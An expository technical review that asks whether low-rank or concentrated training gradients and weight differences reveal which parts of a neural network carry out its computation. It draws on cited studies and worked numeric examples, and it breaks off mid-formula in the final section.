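# Whether low-rank or concentrated training gradients reveal which parts of a neural network do the work

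## Gradients, updates and what it means for a part to do the work

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers, and the adjustable numbers are its weights. Training sets the weights by measuring the network's error on example data, working out how the error depends on each weight, changing all the weights slightly, and repeating these steps many thousands of times. A large network has billions of weights, but most of the change is often concentrated in a few directions or a few units. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in a late layer of four quite different networks, from a purely linear one to an image-classifying transformer.

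If training acts most strongly on the parts of a network that carry out its computation, researchers who study how trained networks compute their answers could use a record of training to find those parts. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) made an early, related argument. It reported that in image classifiers the gradient soon came to lie almost entirely in a handful of directions, as many as there were classes in the data. A step along those directions alone should then lower the error about as much as a full step, so perhaps learning happens there. The claim that the same directions also carry out the finished network's computation is stronger, and testing it requires some definitions.

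### From the gradient to the weight difference

A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Each row of W holds the weights into one output unit. The loss L is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones over some set of examples. The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights at one moment of training. For one layer, it is a matrix G of the same shape as W, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases.

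Plain gradient descent replaces W with W − ηG, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates G from a small random batch of examples. The update is the change the optimiser makes to the weights in one step. The weight difference, ΔW, is the weights after a stretch of training minus the weights before it, which equals the sum of the updates in between.

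Under plain gradient descent, an update is the gradient reversed and rescaled. Many large models train with the AdamW optimiser instead, and *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) lists several effects that shape its updates. Momentum blends in gradients from tens of earlier steps. Adaptive scaling divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradient sizes, which reduces the contrast between weights with large and small gradients. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, regardless of the loss. If the network trains on several tasks together, their gradients partly cancel when summed. In small transformers that Xu trained on modular arithmetic, a nudge along the leading gradient directions shifted a probe of the learned features more than 100 times as much as a random nudge did, compared with 3 to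 9 times for the leading update directions. Xu acknowledges that part of this gap is automatic, because the probe and the gradient share the same derivatives.

Over many steps, the direction of the total weight change moves further from those of the individual gradients, even under plain SGD. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, give an example with two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(1000x² + y²). There are two training examples, whose losses equal this one plus or minus 100xy. At x = 0 and y = 0.5, one example gives the gradient (50, 0.5) and the other gives (−50, 0.5). Each step is almost entirely in x, but the x steps cancel over time while the small y steps add up, so the total change is mostly in y. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found something similar in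 one run of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), where about 8% of the weights received gradients that cancelled out by the end.

### Directions, rank and energy

Suppose that training changes a layer with two inputs and two outputs by the matrix on the left:

```
| 3   0 |     | 1.5   1.5 |     |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4   5 |  =  | 4.5   4.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

Every matrix splits in this way into pieces that each turn one pattern of inputs into one pattern of outputs. These patterns are the matrix's singular directions, and the strength of each piece is its singular value. In this example, the output of the first piece depends only on the sum of the two inputs, and the output of the second only on their difference. Their singular values are about 6.7 and 2.2.

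Exact rank is the number of non-zero singular values. Here it is 2, the most that a matrix of this size can have. Energy share is the fraction of the matrix's squared length, the sum of its squared entries, that lies in chosen directions or entries. Here that sum is 50 and the first piece accounts for 45, so the leading direction has an energy share of 90%. A matrix is low-rank in the loose sense used here if nearly all its energy lies in a few singular directions, whatever its exact rank. Mukherjee and colleagues report exact ranks above 99% of the maximum for weight differences from reinforcement learning, but exact rank alone doesn't determine how the energy is spread.

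A change can also be concentrated, with most of its energy in a few units, gates, layers or individual weights. In the example, the second output unit has 82% of the energy. Concentration is a separate property from low rank. For instance, the leading piece by itself would change the top right weight by 1.5, although training did not change that weight.

Researchers compute these shares differently, so published figures may not be comparable. Gur-Ari and colleagues use squared lengths. Song and colleagues divide the lengths without squaring, which turns the 90% above into 95%. If the singular values are added up unsquared, the leading direction has only 75%. The choice makes a large difference on real gradients. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) measured Pythia models, a family of open language models, and found half of the squared total in between a few and about 20 directions. The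 top 128 directions had only 46 to 68% of the unsquared total.

The habit of keeping the leading directions rests on a classical theorem that the r strongest pieces of a matrix add up to the closest possible matrix of rank r. But "closest" refers to squared differences between entries and doesn't take into account the inputs the network receives. For the input (1, −1), the full change to the example layer produces (3, −1), while the leading piece, with 90% of the energy, produces (0, 0). On a task where all the inputs are multiples of this one, the weak direction produces the layer's entire change in output.

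Curvature is another way to pick out directions, this time in the space of all the weights. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along its eigenvector. The dominant subspace is the span of the few sharpest directions. In the two-weight example, the Hessian has 1000 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the dominant subspace is the x axis. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5). Its energy share along x is 99.75%, but more than two thirds of the remaining loss comes from y. *Worker Disagreement* found a comparable split in real networks.

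*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) studies a setting where several copies of a network train separately and average their weights at intervals. The gradients lay mostly in the dominant subspace, but the combined updates that kept training going lay mostly outside it.

### Needing, transplanting and learning

People who say that part of a network "does the work" may be referring to any of three experiments, whose results are not interchangeable.

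Ablation tests which components a trained model depends on. The experimenter removes a component, or replaces its output with a constant, and measures how much worse the model performs. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) uses zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to the component's average output over many inputs. For both, the score is the intact model's accuracy minus the ablated model's. This score measures causal importance, which is how much the model's behaviour changes when someone intervenes on the component.

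Transplanting tests which part of a weight change is enough to reproduce a new behaviour. The experimenter adds a piece of ΔW, such as its leading singular directions, to the model from before fine-tuning and checks whether the behaviour appears.

Restricted training tests whether a subset of a model's weights is enough for learning when the rest stay frozen. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned two models in full, noted which weights changed, and then restarted training with the gradient set to zero for all other weights. The restricted runs matched or beat the full ones on every task in the comparison.

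Even in a toy network, different ways of identifying which part does the work can give very different answers. Let the output be g·h(x), where h is a large circuit that already computes something useful and g is a single gating weight that starts at 0. Fine-tuning moves g to 1, and a new behaviour appears. At the start, only g has a nonzero gradient, because changing h cannot affect the output while g is 0. Transplanting the new value of g is enough to reproduce the behaviour, and training g with h frozen is enough to learn it. But ablating h removes the behaviour, and h does nearly all of the computation.

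Ablation can also understate a component's role when another component duplicates it. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, ablating one has no effect, even though transplanting that component into a model that lacks both would restore the behaviour. Restricted training is also ambiguous, because many different sets of weights may be enough to learn a task. Success with one set does not show that ordinary training relied on it, or that another set would have failed.

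### The hypothesis in two strengths

The strong form of the hypothesis is that the leading directions, or the units with the largest changes, identify the mechanism. Removing them should then eliminate the behaviour, and keeping only them should preserve it, while the same tests on other directions of the same size should have neither effect. The weak form is only that they provide a useful shortlist, which includes the real mechanism more often than expected by chance.

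*Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, a forum post about a small digit classifier, tentatively suggests something close to the strong form, that the singular vectors might correspond to phase changes in the network's capabilities. Another post, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, is closer to the weak form. It describes recording every weight change outside the embeddings in a three-layer language model, picking out neurons with unusually large changes, guessing from the training text which words each neuron affected, and checking the guesses with zero ablation. Of 46 candidate neurons, 23 showed at least some link to the guessed words, and none of those 23 were in the early layers.

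For gradients, a perfect fit is enough to refute the strong form. A network with one weight w, input 1, target 2 and loss ½(w − 2)² has gradient w − 2, which is zero at w = 2. Yet deleting the weight would reduce the output from 2 to 0. The same holds for networks of any size. In the linear networks that Balzano and colleagues analyse, each layer's gradient is a product of matrices that includes the residual, which is the outputs minus the targets. When the residual is zero, the gradient is zero in every layer, although every layer still contributes to the output. In a small classifier that Gur-Ari and colleagues solve, the gradient shrinks gradually, in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, while the classifier continues to classify inputs.

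Unlike the gradient, the weight difference ΔW does not vanish at a perfect fit. This makes it helpful for a network trained from scratch, but much less so after fine-tuning, because it leaves out everything that earlier training put in place, such as the circuit h behind its gate. A weight may therefore be indispensable even if fine-tuning did not change it.

### Rival readings and random controls

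Where leading directions do turn out to matter, there may still be some other reason why they lead. The main candidates are these:

- Shared structure in the data can produce the pattern, since a gradient is a sum of products of inputs and errors; Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, show that two simple terms dominate it in two-layer networks, one of them aligned with a strong direction in the input data.
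- Curvature turns small random displacements along steep directions into large gradients, and Song and colleagues saw the alignment disappear quickly when they switched from random batches to the full training set.
- Optimiser effects such as momentum, scaling and weight decay can create a concentration that the gradient lacks, or hide one that it has.
- Redundancy lets several components that back one another up all receive large gradients, though the model can spare any one of them: in Ye's sorting transformers, ablating such components singly cost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on average, and ablating them jointly cost 43.8.
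- Numerical precision can make small changes invisible, because bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps so few digits that 1 + 0.001 rounds back to 1.

The readings are compatible. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate, so a weight may look untouched for many steps and then jump. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) think that rounding explains only part of the pattern in reinforcement learning. On their account, the geometry of the pretrained model steers the larger changes to particular weights, and rounding hides the small changes elsewhere. When they raised the learning rate so that more changes survived rounding, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

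Each test therefore needs a random control, which is a randomly chosen direction or set of weights of the same size, treated in the same way as the selected one. Xu restricted the gradient for a transformer's attention weights to three leading directions. The model reached 98% test accuracy after 1,525 steps on average, compared with 3,358 without the restriction, but with three random directions it took only 1,425. Xu concludes that the leading directions are "diagnostic rather than causal", which is the weak form of the hypothesis. The control is limited because Xu drew new random directions at every step, so the weights could move in any direction over many steps. Three fixed random directions might do worse.

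Overlap between runs also needs to be compared with chance. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights had changed in five fine-tuning runs from one starting model. In one attention matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both. Chance alone would give 43%, because each run changes so many weights. Similarly, the forum post's 23 neurons out of 46 are hard to judge without knowing how many of 46 randomly drawn neurons would pass the same check.

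The leading gradient directions are also worth measuring twice, because directions that change with the sample are poor candidates for a stable mechanism. Thomas split a single batch in two, computed the top 128 gradient directions from each half at the same training step, and found that only about 39 of them reproduced.

A control deletion of "the same size" can match either the number of directions deleted or the energy removed. Leading directions have more energy than others by definition, so deleting one removes more of ΔW than deleting a random one does. In the two-by-two example, deleting the leading direction removes 90% of the energy, while deleting a random input direction removes half on average. If deleting the leading direction hurts performance more, the reason may be only that it removes more of ΔW. A convincing test of the strong form therefore needs both controls.

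## Why gradients come out low-rank: the theory

The chain rule alone explains part of why gradients are low-rank. In a layer that computes z = Wx, raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small ε raises the output zᵢ by εxⱼ and leaves the other outputs unchanged. If the error signal δᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with zᵢ, the gradient for that weight is δᵢxⱼ. The gradient matrix is therefore the outer product G = δxᵀ. Every row is a multiple of xᵀ and every column is a multiple of δ, so its rank is 1, or 0 if either factor is zero.

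A layer usually processes many inputs with the same weights. A batch contains many examples, and a language model passes every token (a word or part of a word) through the same matrices. The contributions add up:

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ

Each term raises the rank by at most 1, so the rank of G cannot exceed n. The layers before W determine the inputs x, and the later layers and the labels determine the errors δ, but the bound holds for any x and δ. It therefore does not depend on what the network computes, and applies equally to a trained model, an untrained one and one learning random labels.

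### Reading the factors

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) checked the bound on two language models, GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. They computed one gradient for each of 100 prompts from a dataset of altered facts, using the loss on only the model's next word. They looked at the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and sit between the attention layers that move information between tokens. Outside the last block, the gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time. In the last block the rank was 1, because no later attention layer carries the error back to the earlier tokens.

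The energy was more concentrated than these ranks suggest. In GPT-2 XL, most tokens had error signals close to zero. The large signals were mainly in the first layers, at the subject of the sentence, and about a quarter to halfway up the network, at the final token.

The factors can also be decoded into words. A language model ends with a matrix that turns its internal vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and Katz and colleagues applied that matrix to the factors of the gradient. When they computed the gradient for training GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the error factors in most layers decoded to "Paris" or to related words such as "Macron". This follows from the form of the loss. At the top of the network, the error signal is a weighted sum of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Each word's weight is its predicted probability, except that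 the target's weight is its probability minus 1. Connections that skip layers carry this vector down to the earlier layers.

A feed-forward block has two matrices, and the paper describes their updates as "imprint and shift". The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the inputs it has just received, and the update to the second shifts the block's output towards the target word. The researchers built a rank-one update by hand from the final token's input and the target's embedding, without computing any gradient. It produced the new answer in 99.4% of 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, but worked on only 41.6% of paraphrased prompts, compared with 71.9% for ROME, a specialised editing method.

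So the factors show the input the model received and the target answer. Both are facts about the training example, and the model could compute the same answer in many ways. The readings are least clear in the early layers. They come from single edits under plain gradient descent, whereas optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient matrix and can change its rank.

In ordinary training, a batch often has far more tokens than a layer has rows or columns. The bound then doesn't restrict the gradient's rank, and a gradient is low-rank only if its terms resemble one another.

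### A shared input can dominate the gradient

Suppose that one output unit has two input connections and trains on two examples, with inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first connection receives 3 both times, so only the second can tell the examples apart. Let the error signals be 1 and 0.5, meaning that both outputs are too high. The gradient is

1 × (3, 1) + 0.5 × (3, −1) = (4.5, 0.5)

and the first connection has 20.25/20.5 of the energy, or 98.8%. The connection that distinguishes the examples has 1.2%.

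If the errors are instead 1 and −1, so that one output is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the gradient becomes (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2), and the distinguishing connection has all the energy. In general, errors a and b give the gradient (3(a + b), a − b). The shared input therefore has more of the energy unless the errors have opposite signs and their sizes are within a factor of two.

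In the first case, the gradient shifts to the other connection as training continues. Suppose the loss is squared error and both weights start at 0, so errors of 1 and 0.5 correspond to targets of −1 and −0.5. The exact solution sets both weights to −0.25, so the energy of the final weight difference is split equally between them. The first gradient was lopsided because larger inputs make the loss steeper, with a curvature of 18 along the first weight and 2 along the second. At a learning rate of 0.05, one step moves the first weight 90% of the way to its solution and the second weight 10%. After two steps the gradient is (0.045, 0.405), with 98.8% of its energy on the second weight, the distinguishing connection.

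Which of the finished unit's connections appears to matter more depends on the ablation method. Zero ablation of the first connection changes both outputs by 0.75, and zero ablation of the second changes them by 0.25. But mean ablation of the first changes nothing, because its contribution never varies. Mean ablation of the second makes the two outputs identical.

### When the data supply the leading direction

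Real inputs often have something like the shared 3, a direction in which they are much larger or more variable than in others. Sonthalia and colleagues analyse this case with a spiked data model. The inputs are Gaussian, with extra variance along one direction q, called the spike. The rest of the variance, called the bulk, may fall off from one direction to the next. Unlike the constant 3, an input's position along q varies around zero. The standard deviation along the spike is nᵛ, where n is the number of examples and the exponent v sets the spike's strength. In their simulations, which had 750 examples, exponents of 1/8, 3/8 and 3/4 correspond to standard deviations of roughly 2, 12 and 143, compared with at most 1 in any bulk direction.

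The analysis concerns the first-layer gradient of a two-layer network. On the input side, this gradient is mostly a combination of two directions. One is the sum of the bulk parts of the inputs, each weighted by the error on its example, which the paper calls the residue. This residue term depends on the task through the errors. The other direction is q, a property of the inputs that would be the same for any labels. A third term, the interpolant, also points along q on the input side but has the same pattern over the hidden units as the residue term. It is large when the errors correlate with the examples' positions along q.

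With smooth activation functions and some further conditions on the weights and errors, the strength of the spike determines the outcome:

- For exponents below 1/4, the gradient is approximately rank one. It follows the residue term unless the errors correlate strongly with the spike, in which case it points along q.
- Between 1/4 and 1/2, it is approximately rank two, with both terms visible.
- From 1/2 upwards, it is approximately rank one again and points along q.

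Several ordinary training choices also shift the balance:

| Choice | Effect on the first-layer gradient |
|---|---|
| ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, in place of a smooth one | The residue term becomes weaker relative to the data term |
| Random noise added to the inputs | The residue term stands out and the data term fades |
| A penalty on how sensitive the output is to the first-layer weights | The data term grows and the residue term recedes |
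| Weight decay | Little effect when weak; hides both terms when strong enough |

Some theories divide the network's output by the number of hidden units, m, and others by √m, and this choice also affects the gradient. Dividing by m makes the initial output nearly zero, so the errors are essentially the targets with their signs reversed. In the simulations, the leading gradient direction then stayed stable during training. When the output was divided by √m, the errors depended on the network's random initial outputs, and the leading direction changed considerably. At one intermediate spike strength, the gradient switched from the residue direction to q partway through training, but the switch was not visible in the loss, which fell smoothly.

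Sonthalia and colleagues also tried two real datasets. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they estimated an exponent of 0.78, and the leading gradient direction was the one in the data. Heavy input noise suppressed that direction, and the residue term led instead. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which a pretrained network had converted into 512 features, they estimated an exponent of 0.36, and the residue term led until a strong sensitivity penalty made a data direction lead. The noise and the penalty are useful interventions because they change the leading direction without changing the labels.

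This strongly supports the data reading of low-rank gradients, at least in the first layer of a shallow network. The proofs assume Gaussian inputs and fewer examples than input dimensions. For the weaker spikes, they also assume that the weights are independent of the data, which stops being true once training begins. A direction that dominates the gradient because of the data may still be useful. If the target depends on q, the network needs to learn q.

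### When the task supplies it

The theory most favourable to the hypothesis assumes Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, and therefore no spike. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-layer network with random initial weights after one gradient step on the first layer, with the second layer held fixed. The numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow in proportion. In this limit the gradient is nearly rank one, and its input direction is the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels.

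This direction carries information only about the linear part of the target function, which is the best approximation that depends on the input through a single weighted sum. If the learning rate exceeds a threshold, the new weight matrix has one singular value clearly larger than the rest, and its singular direction partly aligns with the target's linear part. Below the threshold, the initial random weights mask the update, and the alignment in W vanishes in the limit. The update itself is still nearly rank one, which is a good reason to examine ΔW rather than W.

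The alignment formula also implies that the amount of data limits the overlap. Even for a purely linear target, the squared overlap is at most 50% when there are as many examples as input dimensions, and at most 80% when there are four times as many. If the target has no linear part, as with the absolute value of a weighted sum, the overlap is zero. A large enough step still produces a spike in the weights, but the spike then reflects chance correlations between inputs and labels. An update can therefore be low-rank and still contain no information about the function to be learned.

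This nearly rank-one step can still improve what the network can represent. After the step, Ba and colleagues fitted a regularised linear regression on the hidden units' outputs, using fresh data. If the learning rate stays constant as the network widens, the new features improve on the random ones but cannot beat the best linear model of the raw inputs. If the learning rate grows with the square root of the width, the new features can beat both that model and a wide range of fixed-feature methods for certain nonlinear targets. The result covers only one step, and the inputs have equal variance in every direction, which removes the competing direction that Sonthalia and colleagues added.

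*Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) follows the weights through many training steps. The first case is a one-layer classifier whose inputs come from k clusters, one per class, with the same Gaussian noise around each cluster's mean. The gradient for the weights of class c from one example is again an error times an input, (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of class c and y is 1 if the example belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Each input is a class mean plus noise, so when the noise is small, the accumulated gradients are mostly a combination of the k means.

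They prove that, after an initial period, the weights for each class lie close to the span of the class means. With k classes, the k sharpest directions of the Hessian for those weights also lie close to this span, as do the k leading directions of the average outer product of each gradient with itself. This helps explain why Gur-Ari and colleagues found as many leading directions as classes. The theorem describes where the weights end up, but does not establish which part of each update lowers the loss. Experiments that remove part of the gradient address that question directly.

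The second case needs a two-layer network because no straight boundary separates the two classes. One class consists of two clusters with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the other consists of two clusters with means ν and −ν. During training, the first layer's weights move close to the span of μ and ν, and four leading directions emerge in the second layer, one for each cluster. But training sometimes ends in a poor classifier that fails to distinguish all four clusters. Its weights still align with the leading directions, and the only difference is that the second layer has fewer of them.

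The number of leading directions is therefore informative in this model, since it matches the number of clusters the network can distinguish. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to stop training. Alignment alone does not show that the network has found a good solution. Both proofs require low noise, a fixed number of classes and noise of equal strength in every direction, and the authors say this last condition is crucial. It also makes the class means the only structure in the inputs. The task's structure is then the same as the data's, so the model cannot be used to separate their contributions.

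### From gradients to finished weights

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, make a claim about trained weights. Their gradient is a different quantity from the training gradient. It is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the input of a layer, written ∇f, and it measures how strongly a small change in each input coordinate would change the prediction. Unlike the derivative of the loss, it does not vanish when the network fits its data perfectly. Their "Deep Neural Feature Ansatz" (an ansatz is a proposed form for a solution) is that, in every layer,

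WᵀW ∝ average over the training examples of ∇f ∇fᵀ

The left side shows which input directions the weights amplify, and the right side, the average gradient outer product, shows which directions the output is sensitive to. If the ansatz holds, the directions the weights amplify most are those that most affect the prediction. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) adds that, with surprisingly few samples, a learned predictor's average gradient outer product resembles that of the target function. The weights would then reflect the structure of the task.

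Across 121 classification tasks on tabular data, in networks with five hidden layers, the two matrices had a median correlation above 0.85. For these tasks, the researchers subtracted the initial weights, so the left side is computed from ΔW. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97.

One intervention tested whether the highlighted directions matter. A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy had its strongest first-layer weights on the pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eye region that the average gradient outer product marked lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. This is good evidence that concentrated weights can reveal which inputs a network uses, including ones a person would not expect. A random mask of the same size would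 have been a stricter comparison than the lips. The test also doesn't show what the later layers compute from the eyes.

Some of the agreement is automatic. For a network f(x) = g(Wx), where g is everything after the layer, the chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, so the right side equals WᵀMW, with M the average of ∇g ∇gᵀ. The network can therefore only be sensitive to input directions that W passes on, whether or not it has learned anything. The substantive claim of the ansatz is that M does not reweight those directions much. In the extreme case of one training example and weights that start at zero, every update is an error times the same input x, and both sides are multiples of xxᵀ from the first step on.

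The proofs by Radhakrishnan and colleagues cover restricted cases. Some require first-layer weights that start at zero, along with a single training example, a single training step or a linear network. The most general proof allows deep ReLU networks, but it treats the later layers as random and infinitely wide, and averages over them. It holds for any first-layer weights, whether or not training produced them. None of the proofs covers a nonlinear network whose layers all learn together. The evidence for that case is the measured correlations, which were higher when the initial weights were near zero and the network was not too wide.

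Balzano and colleagues explain that when a network has no nonlinear functions between its layers and the best linear map from inputs to targets has low rank, gradient descent changes each weight matrix only within a low-rank subspace throughout training. In this case, the few directions that change implement the whole learned function. Balzano and colleagues also note that the theory of how low rank emerges is almost entirely limited to networks without these nonlinear functions.

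Weight decay also pushes the weights towards low rank, regardless of the task. If every step first shrinks the weights by a fraction s and then subtracts the learning rate times the batch gradient, an update shrinks to (1 − s)ᵗ of its original size after t further steps. The current weights are therefore close to a sum of recent gradients, each with a rank no higher than the number of examples in its batch (or the number of tokens, where a layer processes several per example). Smaller batches and faster shrinkage lower the possible rank, and so does a higher learning rate, since s normally grows with it.

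The resulting limit on rank is often loose. With s = 0.01, an update takes about 460 steps to fade to 1% of its size, so batches of 8 examples allow a rank of nearly 3,700, more than many layers could have. With s = 0.0001, the limit is a hundred times higher. The argument predicts whether the rank should rise or fall when s or the batch size changes. But in layers where the limit exceeds the layer's size, other causes must explain most of the low rank.

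The objection that gradients vanish at a perfect fit also applies less under weight decay. When training settles, the gradient step cancels the shrinkage instead of going to zero, so sW = −ηG, where G is now the gradient over all the data. The weights and the gradient then have the same singular directions, in the same order of strength. In the two-input example, mild weight decay leaves both weights close to −0.25, and the final gradient's energy is split almost equally between the connections, unlike that of the earlier gradients. The equation holds only at the end of training, and only for plain gradient descent, because AdamW's adaptive scaling changes the singular directions.

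## Training with part of the gradient removed

A gradient can be low-rank because of the data, the curvature or the task, so its leading directions may not be the ones in which the network learns. To test this directly, researchers delete part of every update during training and check whether the loss still falls. The first of these experiments tested an argument by Gur-Ari and colleagues, who had measured gradients without removing any part of them.

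### The share of the gradient in the sharpest directions

Gur-Ari and colleagues trained three image classifiers with SGD. One was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on MNIST. The other two, a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, were trained on CIFAR-10. Training used small batches, but they computed the gradient g and the Hessian H over the whole training set. They then projected g onto the dominant subspace, which is spanned by the k eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes. In all three networks, this projection, g_top, accounted for a small share of g's squared norm at first, but that share rose close to 1 early in training.

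For a wider range of settings they used a measure that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. They estimated that a random vector would score about 0.87 if it lay inside the dominant subspace and far lower if it were drawn from the full weight space. The measured averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The two lowest came from networks trained on random labels, which follow no general rule and can only be memorised. The concentration therefore doesn't depend on the network finding a rule.

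The dominant subspace, spanned by the ten sharpest directions, also changed little after about 100 steps, whereas the space spanned by the next ten kept changing. The number of sharp directions depended on the labels. When the researchers relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained.

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* based the suggestion in its title on these measurements. To a linear approximation, the step −ηg lowers the loss by η‖g‖², so a step along g_top alone should do almost as well. If the subspace also barely moves, a whole training run might need only about ten directions out of many thousands. The paper acknowledges that repeated steps along g_top could change the curvature or make the subspace move, and it leaves testing this to later work.

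Even if the inference had held, it would not have identified the important components. The sharpest direction in the MNIST network had non-zero entries throughout the weights. The largest entries were in the last layer, but they were only about four times the size of a typical entry in the first hidden layer.

### Keeping or deleting the dominant part

Song and colleagues ran the missing experiment on three small networks:

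| Network | Data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 5,000 MNIST digits | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 sentences to classify as positive or negative | 0.001 |

They trained each network with ordinary SGD until the dominant subspace held more than 95% of the gradient's length, which is an energy share of about 90%. They then compared continuing with ordinary SGD to two variants. Dom-SGD kept only the projection of each update onto the dominant subspace. Bulk-SGD kept only the remainder, which lies in what they call the bulk subspace. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step, so Dom-SGD could follow it if it moved.

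Under Dom-SGD the training loss stopped falling, and in the long run it rose slowly. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update. The networks still had a lot to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, and on two standard image architectures, VGG11 and ResNet8.

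The distance the weights moved after the switch is consistent with this. Under Dom-SGD they stayed close to where they were at the switch, while under Bulk-SGD they moved away about as fast as under ordinary SGD. For these networks, a high share of the gradient's energy did not identify the directions that lower the loss. The evidence comes from small models and datasets, but the effect is large and appeared in every setting tested.

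### How a large gradient achieves little

The linear approximation is where the original argument fails. Take the loss ½(100x² + y²) at x = 1 and y = 10, with a learning rate of 0.0199. The loss is 100, and each weight accounts for 50 of it. One step of gradient descent gives:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100 | 10 |
| Energy share of the gradient | 99% | 1% |
| Value after the step | −0.99 | 9.801 |
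| Fall in loss predicted by the slope alone | 199 | 1.99 |
| Actual fall in loss | 0.995 | 1.970 |

The slope along x predicts a fall of 199, which is more than the whole loss, but the step crosses the valley and lands almost as high on the other side. The curvature along y is low, so the slope there predicts the fall almost exactly. The y direction has 1% of the squared gradient but accounts for about two thirds of the fall in loss.

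The result depends on the learning rate. At 0.01, the same gradient moves x exactly to 0, and x accounts for 98% of the fall in the loss. So how the gradient's energy is divided between directions doesn't by itself determine which direction lowers the loss.

In general, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature along x. Here that factor is −0.99, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks by only 1%. At a learning rate of 2/λ = 0.02, x would alternate between 1 and −1 forever, and at a higher rate it would grow. Real networks trained on the full dataset with a large learning rate tend to approach this threshold. Their sharpness, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, rises until it is near 2/η and then stays around that value, which is called the edge of stability. Unlike in the example, a network's curvature changes as its weights move, and the oscillation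 keeps it from rising much further. When Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network this way at a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient shifted into the dominant subspace as the sharpness reached 20. Projecting the updates onto that subspace stopped progress here too.

At small learning rates, noise from the random choice of batches keeps the oscillation from dying out. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and batch noise has left x at 0.3 while y is 10. The gradient is (30, 10), with 90% of its energy along x, although x accounts for only 4.5 of the total loss of 54.5. Each step brings x a tenth of the way back to 0, and the noise in later batches pushes it away again. If the noise stops, x falls to about 0.0015 within 50 steps while y falls only to 9.5, leaving the gradient almost entirely along y.

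Gur-Ari and colleagues could find the alignment even though they measured the gradient over the whole training set, because batch noise had already displaced the weights and the exact gradient at the displaced point leads back down the steep side of the valley. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) adds that batch noise is strongest along the sharp directions. In its experiments, the ten leading directions of the batch gradients nearly coincided with the ten sharpest directions of the loss.

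Song and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the noise. The alignment disappeared when they switched to the full training set and returned when they switched back to batches. Smaller batches strengthened it, and so did adding random noise to full-dataset training. Yet the weights followed almost the same path with and without batch noise. This is strong evidence for the curvature interpretation of concentrated gradients, since the alignment could appear or disappear with little effect on what the network learned.

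Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, work out when an update along the sharp directions does harm. They analyse quadratic losses, like the one above, with Gaussian noise added to each gradient. For a single direction with curvature λ, displacement c from the minimum and noise variance κ², a step lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²)

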